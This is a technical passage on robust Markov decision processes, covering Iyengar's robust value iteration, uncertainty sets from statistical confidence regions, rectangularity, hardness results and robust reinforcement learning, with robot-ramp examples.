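### Robust value iteration

For tasks without a fixed end, the equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of ( min over p in P(s, a) of Σ over s′ of p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ] ).

Iyengar proves that repeated substitution converges to the solution from any starting guess, even though the adversary may choose different probabilities for different guesses. Suppose two guesses U and V differ by at most 1 in every state, and let p be the adversary's worst choice of probabilities for V. If the adversary uses the same p against U, the two discounted averages differ by at most γ. Its best choice against U gives a value no higher than p does, so the result for U exceeds the result for V by at most γ. The same argument works with U and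 V exchanged. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, and there is exactly one solution.

When each state has finitely many actions, a policy that always takes the maximising action is optimal. It needs no memory and no random choices, just as in an ordinary MDP.

To illustrate the method, suppose the robot climbs a ramp every day, with γ = 0.9. A fast climb earns 10 if it succeeds. If it fails, the robot earns nothing and spends the next day in repair. A slow climb earns 7 and never fails. The success probability of a fast climb can be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.97.

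Starting from a guess of zero everywhere, fast is better in the first round, with a value of 8.1 against 7 for slow. The second round also counts future rewards. Slow is now worth 7 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 14.3, and fast is worth 0.81 × (10 + 7.3) = 14.0, because a robot that fails a climb also loses the following day. Slow remains better in every later round, and the value of a robot that is ready to climb converges to 70. Always going fast would guarantee only about 69. Under a nominal model with a success probability of 0.9, going fast would be worth 82.6, so if that model is right, the robot earns 12.6 less by going slow.

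The other standard methods carry over less well. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, has a robust version, but Iyengar notes that the evaluation step is itself an optimisation problem and usually requires a lot of computation. The third classical method turns an MDP into a linear program, which fast general solvers can handle. The natural robust analogue of this program is not convex, and Iyengar found no tractable substitute.

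### How data fix the size of the set

A robust MDP needs somebody to supply P(s, a). Iyengar's answer is to use the confidence region of a statistical estimate. If the records contain n uses of action a in state s, the estimate p̂ is the share of those uses that led to each next state. The set then contains every distribution p that is close enough to p̂ in relative entropy (also called Kullback-Leibler divergence):

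D(p ‖ p̂) = Σ over s′ of p(s′) ln( p(s′) / p̂(s′) ) ≤ t.

This quantity is zero if the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. For large n, 2n times the relative entropy between the true distribution and the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of possible next states minus one. For 95 per cent confidence, t is the 95th percentile of that chi-squared distribution divided by 2n.

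A climb has two outcomes, so there is one degree of freedom, and the tabulated value is 3.84. Suppose 90 per cent of the recorded fast climbs on the dry ramp succeeded.

| Recorded climbs | t | Lowest success probability in the set | Worst case, fast | Choice (slow earns 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.192 | 0.67 | 6.7 | Slow |
| 20 | 0.096 | 0.75 | 7.5 | Fast |
| 50 | 0.038 | 0.81 | 8.1 | Fast |
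| 100 | 0.019 | 0.84 | 8.4 | Fast |

The estimate is 0.9 in every row, so an ordinary planner would always go fast. The robust planner switches to going fast only after about 13 observed climbs, or about 22 if the engineers ask for 99 per cent confidence.

Ten climbs are too few for the chi-squared approximation to be accurate. The exact lower limit is about 0.55 instead of 0.67 for nine successes in ten, and 0.78 instead of 0.81 for 45 in 50. Neither correction changes the choice, but both make the ramp look riskier than it does in the table.

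The confidence level also applies to each state-action pair separately. If each of 100 pairs has a 95 per cent confidence set built from independent data, the chance that all 100 sets contain the true transition probabilities is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Iyengar promises "any desired level of confidence in the robust optimal policy", which is attainable, but 95 per cent confidence across all 100 pairs requires about 99.95 per cent for each.

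### Finding the worst distribution

The robust Bellman equation contains a minimisation for every state and action in every round. Let v(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′), the worth of landing in s′. For a relative-entropy set the minimum has a second form, known as the dual, with a single unknown number β:

min over p of Σ p(s′) v(s′) = max over β ≥ 0 of ( −β t − β ln Σ p̂(s′) exp(−v(s′)/β) ).

The search is over one number, however many next states there are. Because the function has a single peak, a computer can find the maximum by repeatedly halving an interval.

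The number β is the adversary's penalty for each unit of relative entropy, like the penalty in Morimoto and Doya's game, except that here the size of the set determines it. Multiplying each estimated probability by exp(−v(s′)/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the worst distribution. This shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones, and the shift is larger when β is smaller.

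For the dry ramp after ten climbs, v is 10 for success and 0 for failure. The formula gives 6.57 at β = 5 and 6.49 at β = 10. It peaks near β = 6.8 at 6.73, which the table rounds to 6.7. No β gives a number above the true worst-case value, so a search that stops early gives a conservative estimate.

### The shape of the set can decide the matter

Iyengar also proposed two approximations to the relative-entropy set that allow exact solutions. The first limits the squared differences, Σ (p(s′) − p̂(s′))² / p̂(s′) ≤ t. The second limits the sum of the absolute differences, as in the budget sets of the ramp example with worn tyres, to √(2t). (Iyengar writes √(2 ln 2 · t), which is the same budget with t measured in bits.)

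Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also considered relative-entropy sets. They added a likelihood region, D(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ t, which swaps the two distributions in the relative entropy. This region contains the distributions p under which the observed data would not have been too unlikely.

With ten recorded climbs, these sets give different results for the ramp, even though they look like variations on one idea. All the figures below use t = 0.192.

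| Set | Worst case for fast, 9 of 10 succeeded | Worst case for fast, 10 of 10 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 6.7 | 10 |
| Squared differences | 7.7 | 10 |
| Absolute differences | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Likelihood region | 6.3 | 8.3 |

After nine successes, the robot goes slow under three of the sets and fast under the squared-difference set. Iyengar calls the squared-difference set a "conservative" approximation, but it is conservative only in the sense that it lies inside the relative-entropy set. A smaller set gives the adversary fewer options, so the policy is less cautious. At a nominal confidence level of 95 per cent, the squared-difference set's actual level in large samples is about 83 per cent with two possible next states and only about 50 per cent with ten.

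The last column is more worrying. If no recorded climb failed, the estimated probability of failure is zero, and the relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that allows a failure, so the set contains only the estimate. After ten successes, the robot then treats the fast way as perfectly safe, even though the method was meant to guard against limited data. Nilim and El Ghaoui avoid this by requiring a reference distribution in which every outcome has a positive probability. They also describe a version of the likelihood region that treats prior knowledge as additional counts, which would let engineers enter a few imaginary failures before the first climb.

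Both papers argue against some simpler sets. Iyengar advises against sets based on the largest single difference or on plain squared distance, because they have no statistical basis and there is no known way to choose their size. Nilim and El Ghaoui object to separate intervals for each probability, which they think represent statistical errors poorly and can make policies very conservative. They see no such difficulty with a short list of complete scenarios. With K scenarios for each distribution, the calculation takes about K times as long as the ordinary one.

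### What the experiments measured

Iyengar tested the method on randomly generated stopping problems, in which a system moves at random between states and the decision maker either stops and collects a reward or incurs a cost and continues at each step. The problems had 100 or 200 states and 10 or 20 steps. For each problem, Iyengar simulated one long run (a million steps for 100 states), estimated the transition probabilities from it, and computed an ordinary policy and robust policies at confidence levels from 5 to 95 per cent.

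At 95 per cent, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary one if the estimated model was exactly right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case within the set. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differ in only a few critical states, which would explain how the robust policy could gain so much in the worst case with only a moderate loss otherwise.

The direction of both results follows from the definitions, since the ordinary policy is the best for the estimated model and the robust policy is the best for the worst case. Only the sizes are informative, and they come from three simulated problems with random rewards and costs. Iyengar calls the results "clearly quite preliminary". (In the printed formula for the ordinary policy's worst case, the action is chosen anew at every step, which would make the ratio exactly 1. This is presumably a misprint.) He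 generated the true transition probabilities himself, so he could have compared the policies on the true system, but neither measure does that. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the robust policy would have been the better one to use.

A second set of experiments measured computing time on random problems with ten actions per state, using the squared-difference set. With 500 states, robust value iteration took between 8 and 9 seconds and ordinary value iteration took just under 5. Both needed about 150 rounds, so the extra time went into finding the worst distributions. The confidence level made hardly any difference.

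The number of states had a larger effect. At 2,000 states the robust version took 650 seconds, nearly five times as long as the 136 seconds for the non-robust version. Theory predicts that this ratio grows at most like the logarithm of the number of states, which rises by about a quarter between 400 and 2,000 states. The measured ratio more than tripled over that range. It was still below the predicted bound, but Iyengar noticed that the gap was narrowing and cautioned that the code needed optimising before anyone could fully trust the times.

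El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) report a more practical test, in path planning. The robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary one, even when the level of uncertainty was only a crude guess. This too is a comparison of worst cases, and the robust strategy cannot do worse than the ordinary one on the uncertainty set it was computed for, so the result is interesting because the advantage remained when the guess was poor.

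### Precursors and a parallel discovery

Research on planning with unknown transition probabilities was forty years old by then. Silver (1963) studied the subject in an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, gave versions of policy iteration for an adversarial nature and for a helpful one, along with a Bayesian method that puts probabilities on the possible models. *Robust Markov Decision Process* describes them as the first to treat the problem as robust optimisation. Iyengar credits them with an early form of the robust equation but notes that they didn't prove that its solution is the robust value, or that their procedure for evaluating a policy converges.

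White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described each distribution by a list of linear inequalities. They thought such inequalities could express both confidence limits and statements in ordinary language, such as that success is at least twice as likely as failure. Iyengar objected that this line of work doesn't explain where the inequalities should come from, and that solving the robust problem took at least ten times the effort of solving the ordinary one.

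The closest earlier work is *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* by Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001). They showed that the general problem is NP-hard but becomes tractable for convex sets, described it as a game against nature, and connected it with H-infinity control and reinforcement learning. Nilim and El Ghaoui remark that Bagnell and colleagues state the recursion for the infinite-horizon problem without proof, and Iyengar says that nobody before him had discussed the central role of rectangularity.

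Iyengar's theory came from economics. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that a person who cannot settle on one probability distribution might judge each option by its lowest expected utility over several distributions. They derived this rule, maxmin expected utility, from axioms about rational preference. Epstein and Schneider extended it to decisions over time and introduced rectangularity. But the economists wanted to justify the rule, and according to Iyengar they offered no way to choose the set of distributions or compute a policy efficiently.

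Nilim and El Ghaoui independently developed much the same method at the same time. Their first main result is the recursion, which they also call robust dynamic programming. The second is that the controller does equally well whether it or nature chooses first, because nature can choose the worst distribution for each state and action in advance without one choice restricting another. The third is that with likelihood or relative-entropy sets, "robustness can be added at practically no extra computing cost".

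Iyengar learned of Nilim and El Ghaoui's technical report while preparing his own for publication. In his revised version of May 2004, he concedes that they were first with the confidence-region sets and the fast methods for solving the resulting problems. But he objects that they assumed convex sets, hadn't proved that their recursion gives the robust value, and had overlooked rectangularity.

The papers Nilim and El Ghaoui later published answer the first two objections. Their conference paper doesn't require convexity, and the abstract of their journal article includes the phrase "possibly nonconvex sets". The conference paper refers to a technical report of January 2004 for the proofs. The third objection is partly right. The conference paper never uses the word "rectangularity", but it lets nature choose separately at every time step and for every action, which is a large part of what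 rectangularity means.

The assumption of independence between states is less explicit. Their likelihood region sets a single limit on the errors in the whole transition matrix, but the recursion gives each state the largest error that this limit would allow if the estimates for all the other states were exact. Nature can therefore use the whole allowance in every state at once, much as the adversary on the two ramps could choose a different tyre for each.

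According to ModelDB, Morimoto and Doya's journal article cites the conference paper, so they knew of this work by then. Iyengar's article appeared in May 2005 and El Ghaoui and Nilim's in September. In the abstract of the 2004 report, Iyengar wrote "We identify families of sets" that keep the amount of computation low. In the published abstract, he instead discusses "techniques from Nilim and El Ghaoui" for constructing them, and the theory of rectangularity remains his own contribution. He also added the result that robust dynamic programming is equivalent to a zero-sum game in which each player sees every earlier move, which brings his definition closer to Morimoto and Doya's.

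## Whether the adversary may choose afresh at every step

Two engineers can agree on every set P(s, a) and still define robustness differently, because the sets specify which transition probabilities are possible but not whether they can change while the robot is working. On the daily ramp, where a fast climb succeeds with a probability between 0.81 and 0.97, one engineer may think the probability changes with the weather. The other may think it depends on the robot's motor, so it is unknown but the same every day.

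Iyengar calls these the dynamic and the static model of the adversary. A dynamic adversary may pick a different distribution from P(s, a) each time the agent takes action a in state s. A static adversary picks one distribution for each state-action pair before the start and has to keep it:

- dynamic: min over p₀, p₁, p₂, … of E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],
- static: the same minimum, but with p₀ = p₁ = p₂ = … .

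Rectangularity over time, and with it the robust Bellman equation, describes the dynamic adversary. Iyengar suggests choosing between the static and dynamic models by comparing how fast the world changes with how soon the agent returns to the same state. For example, traffic may have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, which favours the dynamic model. The static model fits a data network better, because the network works so fast that its delays may hardly change between two visits to a node.

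### An urn with impossible contents

The two models coincide if no state recurs, but it can still be wrong to assume that the adversary's choices are independent. Iyengar shows this with an example from Epstein and Schneider, based on a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green. Somebody draws a ball and hides it. The decision maker first learns whether it is green, and then its colour.

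Let b be the probability that the ball is blue, and suppose that b lies between 1/6 and 1/2. There are then two transitions:

1. The ball is not green with probability 1/3 + b.
2. If it is not green, it is red with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + b).

The product is 1/3 for every b, as it should be, since 30 of the 90 balls are red.

Under rectangularity, the adversary may use b = 1/2 for the first transition and b = 1/6 for the second. The ball is then not green with probability 5/6, and a ball that is not green is red with probability 2/3. The overall probabilities are therefore 5/9 for red, 5/18 for blue and 1/6 for green, which would require 50 red balls in an urn of 90.

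Each choice of b is possible by itself, but the two belong to different urns, one with 45 blue balls and one with 15. The unknown b cancels only if it is the same in both transitions. Iyengar explains that rectangularity in effect adds a second, independent copy of the urn for the second transition.

The mistake can change a decision. Suppose that a red ball wins 90, so the expected prize is 30 with any real urn. An adversary with two urns would use b = 1/6 first and b = 1/2 second, which lowers the probability of red to 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5 and the expected prize to 18. A rectangular planner would therefore accept 25 for certain instead of a bet worth 30.

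A static adversary would do just as much damage here. It has to keep one distribution for each state-action pair, but the two transitions start from different states, so it can use a different b for each. The model has no shared factor linking the states, such as the tyre tread that affected both the icy and the muddy ramp. Repeated visits to the same state are a separate difficulty.

Iyengar nevertheless considers rectangularity often appropriate for tasks with a fixed number of steps, because the ambiguity in different periods typically has independent sources.

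### When the two adversaries do equal harm

A stationary policy selects actions using only the current state, not the history or the time step. Iyengar's Lemma 3 shows that any such policy has the same value in the static and dynamic models, even when states are visited repeatedly, if the adversary has a separate set P(s, a) for each state-action pair.

The proof is short. A static adversary has fewer options, so the policy's static value is at least its dynamic value, V. For the other direction, pick the distribution in each state that is worst given V, and keep it forever. The policy's value under this fixed law satisfies the same equation as V. That equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal. A static adversary could have chosen this law, so the static value is at most V. (If a set has no single worst distribution, one that is nearly the worst will do.)

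If the robot on the daily ramp always goes fast, the adversary faces the same problem every time the robot is ready to climb. The adversary's best choice is 0.81 each time, so the guarantee is about 69 whether or not the adversary may change its choice.

Iyengar concludes that the problems with rectangularity disappear for stationary policies. This holds for repeated visits to a state but not for links between states, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. A system has two positions and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. From either position, it goes to the first with probability λ and to the second with probability 1 − λ, so the same unknown λ applies to both. The system starts in the first position, and the agent has only one action.

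An adversary who may change λ alternates it between 0 and 1, so the system moves at every step and earns nothing. If the adversary has to keep one λ, its best choice for γ = 0.9 is about 0.47, and the system earns about 5.0. The only available policy is stationary, but its value still depends on whether the adversary may change λ, because the same λ affects both positions.

### What an agent with memory can gain

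Iyengar also remarks that stationary policies are not optimal against a static adversary. If the transition law never changes, an agent with memory can learn it.

Another of Grand-Clément's examples can be restated with ramps. Two ramps look alike, but one always leads to the top and the other never does. The robot picks a ramp, earns 1 at the next step if it has reached the top, and then returns to choose again. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy tosses a coin every time and guarantees an expected return of 2.37. A robot with memory can toss the coin once, then keep using that ramp if it reached the top and use the other from then on if it didn't. This guarantees 4.29, close to the 4.74 it would earn if it knew the right ramp from the start.

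If the adversary may swap the ramps before each attempt, the robot learns nothing from one attempt about the next, and 2.37 is the best guarantee even with memory. Lemma 3 doesn't cover this set, because each law fixes the outcome of both actions at once. Both definitions still give each stationary policy the same guarantee here, though the best policy differs between them. The guarantees match because the robot always chooses in the same state and the same law is the most harmful every time.

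However, learning doesn't always improve the guarantee. If the success probability on the daily ramp is fixed at 0.81, the best choice is to go slow and earn 70, so no amount of learning can guarantee more than 70. Even a single fast climb to test the ramp would lower the guarantee to 69.9. If the probability is instead 0.97, always going fast would earn about 94, but a robot that maximises its worst case never goes fast and so never learns this.

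The same is true of every (s,a)-rectangular set, at least when there are finitely many states and actions and a worst distribution exists for each state-action pair. If the adversary fixes the distributions that are worst in the robust Bellman equation, the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for that one model, so no policy, with or without memory, can earn more than the equation's solution in that model. Grand-Clément reaches the same conclusion by a duality argument.

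Iyengar's remark is therefore too strong for his own sets if the worst case is the only measure. It makes more sense if performance is compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, as Thomas Cover did for universal portfolios, an investment method Iyengar refers to. A robot that never tests a good ramp does badly by that kind of comparison.

The two look-alike ramps are an exception because their set contains only two laws, each covering both ramps. If the adversary could also fix the success probability at one half on both ramps, there would be nothing useful to learn, and the guarantee would fall back to 2.37.

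### What a dynamic adversary has seen

Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases, according to what the dynamic adversary knows when it chooses:

- It chooses after seeing the current state and action.
- It chooses after seeing the state, but before the agent acts.
- It chooses before seeing the state.

In the first case, any links the engineer puts into the uncertainty set have no effect. The adversary needs a distribution only for the current state-action pair, so it does as much harm as if it could choose from the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains the original one. In the second case, links between states have no effect, but links between actions do. An engineer who assumes either adversary therefore accepts a rectangular model, even if the set they wrote down isn't rectangular.

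If the adversary has to choose before seeing the state, it must act on a belief about where the agent is, and constraints that link its choices in different states still restrict it. The agent's best policy may have to change over time, though the gain from this can be small. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the best guarantee is 5/16 for a policy that depends on the time step and 3/10 for a stationary one.

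*Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) compares the static formulation with a game. In each state of the game, the agent picks an action and nature simultaneously picks a transition law, both knowing all earlier states, actions and laws. Li and Shapiro derive step-by-step equations for this game that do not necessarily require rectangularity. They also prove that the game and the static formulation are equivalent under a condition that covers all the mainstream rectangular sets.

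A planner doesn't need rectangularity to solve the dynamic problem one step at a time. The assumption is needed so that the solution also solves the static problem, in which one unknown law holds throughout. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adds that whenever dynamic programming works for the static formulation, that formulation reduces to the dynamic one.

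### Weaker forms of rectangularity

Because independence between all states and actions can be so pessimistic, researchers have looked for weaker assumptions that still allow efficient planning.

| Form | What the adversary may do | Might the best policy have to randomise? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By state and action | Choose separately for every action in every state | No | Robust value iteration |
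| By state | Choose separately for every state, but jointly for its actions | Yes | Robust value iteration for convex sets, with a small game in each state |
| k-rectangular | Link states, if its remaining options always form one of at most k sets | Yes | Grows with k |
| Factor-based | Choose separately for each of a few factors that many states share | No, if rewards don't depend on the next state | As for the first form under the same condition, otherwise NP-hard |
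| General | Link any states and actions | Yes, and it may need memory too | NP-hard |

**By state.** Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied s-rectangular sets, which can link the actions within a state. They gave an example in which every optimal policy randomises, according to *Robust Markov Decision Process*. The look-alike ramps are another example, because only a coin toss guarantees the robot an even chance on its first attempt.

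If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, some stationary policy is optimal even among policies with memory. However, Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and only simple fractions in the problem, where the robot should take the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. No fraction equals this number, so a computer that works with fractions can only approximate the best policy.

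Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2016) defined **k-rectangular** uncertainty sets, which allow a limited link between the adversary's choices in different states. Whatever the adversary chooses in some states, the options it has left in the others must form one of at most k sets. For example, suppose the robot has to climb two ramps in a row and succeeds on each with probability 0.9. The adversary may lower this to 0.6 on one ramp but not on both. Its options on the second ramp then depend only on whether it has already interfered, so k is 2. The worst chance of climbing both ramps is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, compared with 0.36 if the adversary could interfere on both.

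If the agent can observe the interference, a planner can add a record of it to the state and work backwards as usual. With larger k there are more possibilities to record, so the computation takes longer. Sets that are rectangular by state are the special case k = 1, so the best policy may have to randomise here too.

**Factor-based.** Goyal and Grand-Clément, who wrote *Robust Markov Decision Process*, build every transition distribution from the same few ingredients:

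P(s′ | s, a) = Σ over i of u_i(s, a) · w_i(s′).

The weights u_i(s, a) are known. Each factor w_i is a distribution over next states, which the adversary picks from a separate set for that factor. One factor can affect many states, as a patient's genes do, so the adversary can no longer adjust the transition probabilities at each state separately.

Grand-Clément proves that, if rewards do not depend on the next state, the link does not change a stationary policy's worst-case value, which is exactly the same as under the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains the factor-based one. The adversary does the most harm by making each factor lead to the least valuable next states, and these are the same wherever the agent is now. One choice of factors is therefore the most harmful in every state, so the adversary loses nothing by having to use the same one everywhere. Factors can still make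 a model less conservative, but only because a set built from a few well-estimated factors may be smaller than one estimated separately for every state-action pair.

If rewards depend on the next state, the most harmful factor can differ from state to state, which makes the problem much harder. Grand-Clément shows that even with a single factor, the best policy may need memory and evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard. (He credits ChatGPT with finding the hardness proof.) Earlier papers on factor-based sets claimed that the problem was tractable, and he notes that this is true when rewards don't depend on the next state.

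### Why general sets are hard

Grand-Clément shows that even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard for general sets by adapting a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues that turns the problem into a question about routes. For example, a robot might have no choices and earn 1 each time it is at its base, while the adversary decides how it moves on a given network of roads. The probabilities of leaving each place add up to 1, as always. The probabilities of arriving at each place from all the places in the network must also add up to 1, which links the states.

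The adversary wants to keep the robot away from its base for as long as possible. The adversary's ideal route takes the robot to every other place exactly once before returning it to base. Not every road network has such a route, and no known method can quickly determine whether one exists for all large networks. With n places, the worst-case value is 1/(1 − γⁿ) if the route exists and higher if it doesn't, so a fast way to compute that value would also quickly show whether the route exists.

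Li proves that finding the best policy among those that depend only on the current state and the time is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty set contains only two transition laws. Evaluating a given policy is easy in this case, because one only has to compute its expected cost under each law and take the higher of the two.

His construction starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For each number, the agent chooses between two actions. Under one law, the first action costs that number and the second costs nothing. Under the other law, the costs are swapped. The worst-case cost is the larger of the two groups' sums, so it is lowest when the sums are as close as possible. Finding the best policy therefore means solving the splitting problem, which is NP-hard.

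A robot that tossed a coin for every number would split the expected cost evenly and avoid the difficulty. Li therefore gives a second construction for policies that randomise. It adds choices with an extra cost that the agent can avoid only by committing to a choice, so coin tosses no longer help.

Li's result also affects learning methods that improve a policy through many small changes. In an ordinary MDP, some of these methods are guaranteed to approach the best policy. Li constructs a problem with two laws in which one policy has a worst-case cost of 0 and every slightly different policy does worse, although the best possible cost is −1. A method that accepts only small improvements would get stuck at that policy.

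The problem remains hard with rectangular transition probabilities if the costs are linked. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves this for sets with (s,a)-rectangular transitions and a finite list of possible cost functions. Each cost function in the construction has its own worst transition law, so the list in effect links the transitions again. With γ = 0.9, it is NP-hard even to find a policy whose worst-case cost is within about 0.36 of the best.

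The sets that engineers use may be easier to handle than the ones in these proofs. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues this for sets with one small budget shared by the errors in all states. The hardness proof it examines requires a set with members that differ as much as two distributions can, in every state at once. With a small shared budget, finding the worst case is more like solving a small knapsack problem, which is usually much easier. The comparison is informal, but such sets matter in practice because the budget prevents the adversary from making the largest possible error in every state.

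## Model uncertainty and how a policy is judged under it

Iyengar's method computes a policy from sets of probabilities supplied in advance. Most reinforcement learning agents have to learn from samples instead, and later definitions of robustness reflect this. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez quote two such definitions from surveys, listed in their references as *An Overview of Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Li, 2020) and *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Review of Foundations and Recent Advances* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022).

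### The two survey definitions

Chen and Li describe robust reinforcement learning as taking into account "model uncertainty of the transition probability", so that the optimal policy becomes less sensitive in "perturbed environments". Much of the wording comes from Iyengar, as does the concern about errors in estimated models. Chen and Li add that the agent learns its policy, and that the data usually come from a single environment. The policy may then have to work in a different environment, no matter how many samples were collected.

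Moos and colleagues define robustness as the ability to cope with "variations or uncertainty of one's environment", and give varying physical parameters as their example. This includes variations that involve no estimation error, such as a robot carrying a heavier load today than yesterday when the engineers know both weights exactly.

Physical parameters also tend to affect many states at once. A heavier robot is heavier on every ramp, so the set of models generated by an unknown mass is usually not rectangular. Using robust value iteration with this definition therefore enlarges the set to include robots whose mass changes from one ramp to the next.

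Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez think both definitions align with Morimoto and Doya's. This is more convincing for Moos and colleagues' definition, since Morimoto and Doya tested changes in weight and friction. Chen and Li's definition is closer to Iyengar's. Neither survey definition mentions the worst case. "Cope with" could mean a good average result over the possible environments, a decent result in nearly all of them, or a guarantee for every one.

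### Learning from one system and being judged on others

In the usual learning problem, the nominal model is the training environment itself. The agent can sample this environment but doesn't know its probabilities. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang and Hong, 2023) assumes that the test environment comes from an uncertainty set centred on the training environment. The agent therefore has to estimate how well its policy would do in environments it has no data from.

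Suppose, for example, that a robot earns a reward of 10 for reaching the top of a ramp, which it always does in training. Beside the ramp is a ditch with two winches. One pulls a fallen robot to the top, where it still earns 10, and the other does nothing, so the robot earns 0. The uncertainty set lets an adversary push the robot into the ditch with probability 0.2. The robot's worst-case value is 10 if it would use the working winch and 8 if it would use the other.

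How hard it is to learn the right winch depends on how the agent gets its data. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, distinguish three main settings:

- **A simulator** that can produce a sample from any state and action. The engineers can place the robot in the ditch and try both winches.
- **A fixed dataset.** This is enough if the records cover the situations that matter in the worst case, so at least one winch must appear in them.
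- **Live interaction with the nominal system.** The robot has to get into the ditch by itself, which in this example never happens.

Ghosh and colleagues call the third difficulty an information bottleneck, because transitions that are critical in the worst case may be rare or absent in training. Live interaction also limits experiments, because reckless exploration can damage a real machine. A large state space adds to the difficulty, because the worst-case values may be too irregular for a simple function to approximate, even if it can approximate the ordinary values.

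To measure progress in live interaction, they use robust regret. If the agent follows policy π_k in episode k, its regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σ over k of [ V*(s₁) − V^{π_k}(s₁) ],

where both values are worst-case values. The rewards the agent actually earns in training don't appear in the formula. Suppose that the success probability on the dry ramp is 0.9 in training but may be as low as 0.6 later. Each training climb at full speed earns 9 on average, yet adds 1 to the regret, because going fast has a worst-case value of 6 and going slow has a value of 7.

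### A hardness result and a guarantee

Ghosh and colleagues assume that no model in the uncertainty set allows a transition that is impossible in the nominal system. Citing an earlier hardness result, they warn that online learning can require exponentially many samples without this assumption.

In the ditch example, no number is large enough. Training runs look the same whichever winch works, so the robot can only guess. If it would choose the left winch with probability p, its worst-case value falls short of the optimum by 2(1 − p) if the left winch works and by 2p if the right one does. These two shortfalls average 1 whatever p is, so in at least one of the two cases the expected regret grows by at least 1 per episode on average.

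Sets based on relative entropy satisfy the assumption automatically, which is why the planner with ten successful climbs treated the fast way as perfectly safe. The assumption makes online learning feasible by preventing the adversary from choosing transitions that could not occur during training, so a robot trained under it has no protection against a ditch it could never have fallen into.

With this assumption, and further conditions on the functions used to approximate values, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the regret of their algorithm grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode goes to zero. Their bound depends on what they call the robust Bellman-Eluder dimension, which measures how complex the errors in the estimated worst-case values can be, and not on the number of states or actions.

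A more explicit rate is available for one particular uncertainty set, the R-contamination set. It contains every distribution of the form

(1 − R) P̄(· | s, a) + R q,

where P̄ is the nominal distribution, R is a known number between 0 and 1, and q is any distribution over states. In effect, the nominal system decides what happens with probability 1 − R, and the adversary puts the agent wherever it likes with probability R.

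The adversary's best move is always the state with the lowest value, so the agent doesn't need samples from the perturbed system to work out the worst case. Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a method called robust Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the worst-case value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After observing a reward r and a next state s′, the agent makes the change

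Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ (1 − R) V(s′) + γ R min over all states x of V(x) ].

Here V(x) is the highest Q-value in state x, and η is the learning rate. With R = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning.

Banerjee and Tsukamoto restate an earlier guarantee for this method. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's way of exploring must keep visiting every state-action pair. Let μ be the visiting frequency of the rarest pair, and t_mix the time it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. With a suitable learning rate, all estimates are then within a small multiple of ε of the correct values with high probability. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of steps required is

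(1/μ) · [ 1 / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε²) + t_mix / (1 − γ) ].

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first term in the bracket is ten million. Halving ε multiplies it by four, and raising γ to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000.

This guarantee is consistent with the hardness result, even though the R-contamination set allows transitions that are impossible in the nominal system, because the guarantee requires the agent to visit every state-action pair. If a robot never falls into the ditch, μ = 0 and the number of steps in the formula is infinite.

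Banerjee and Tsukamoto's own contribution is to start learning from better initial Q-values, which a language model predicts from a written description of the task. A statistical test bounds the error of this prediction. The bound on the number of learning rounds depends only on the logarithm of the initial error, so halving that error saves a fixed number of rounds and doesn't improve the final accuracy. They concede that the theorem has limited practical value because the remaining error can dominate the bound. In their experiments, learning converged much faster than the theorem guarantees.

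### Other ways to score the dry ramp

All of these guarantees concern worst-case values. To compare the worst-case criterion with other criteria, suppose that a fast climb on the dry ramp succeeds with probability 0.95, 0.9 or 0.6, depending on the tyres, and that the three cases are equally likely. The expected reward of a fast climb is then 9.5, 9 or 6, while a slow climb still earns 7.

| Criterion | Score for fast | Choice |
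|---|---|---|
| Average over the models | 8.2 | Fast |
| Percentile: level reached with probability of at least 2/3 | 9 | Fast |
| Conditional value at risk, worst two thirds | 7.5 | Fast |
| Conditional value at risk, worst third | 6 | Slow |
| Worst case | 6 | Slow |

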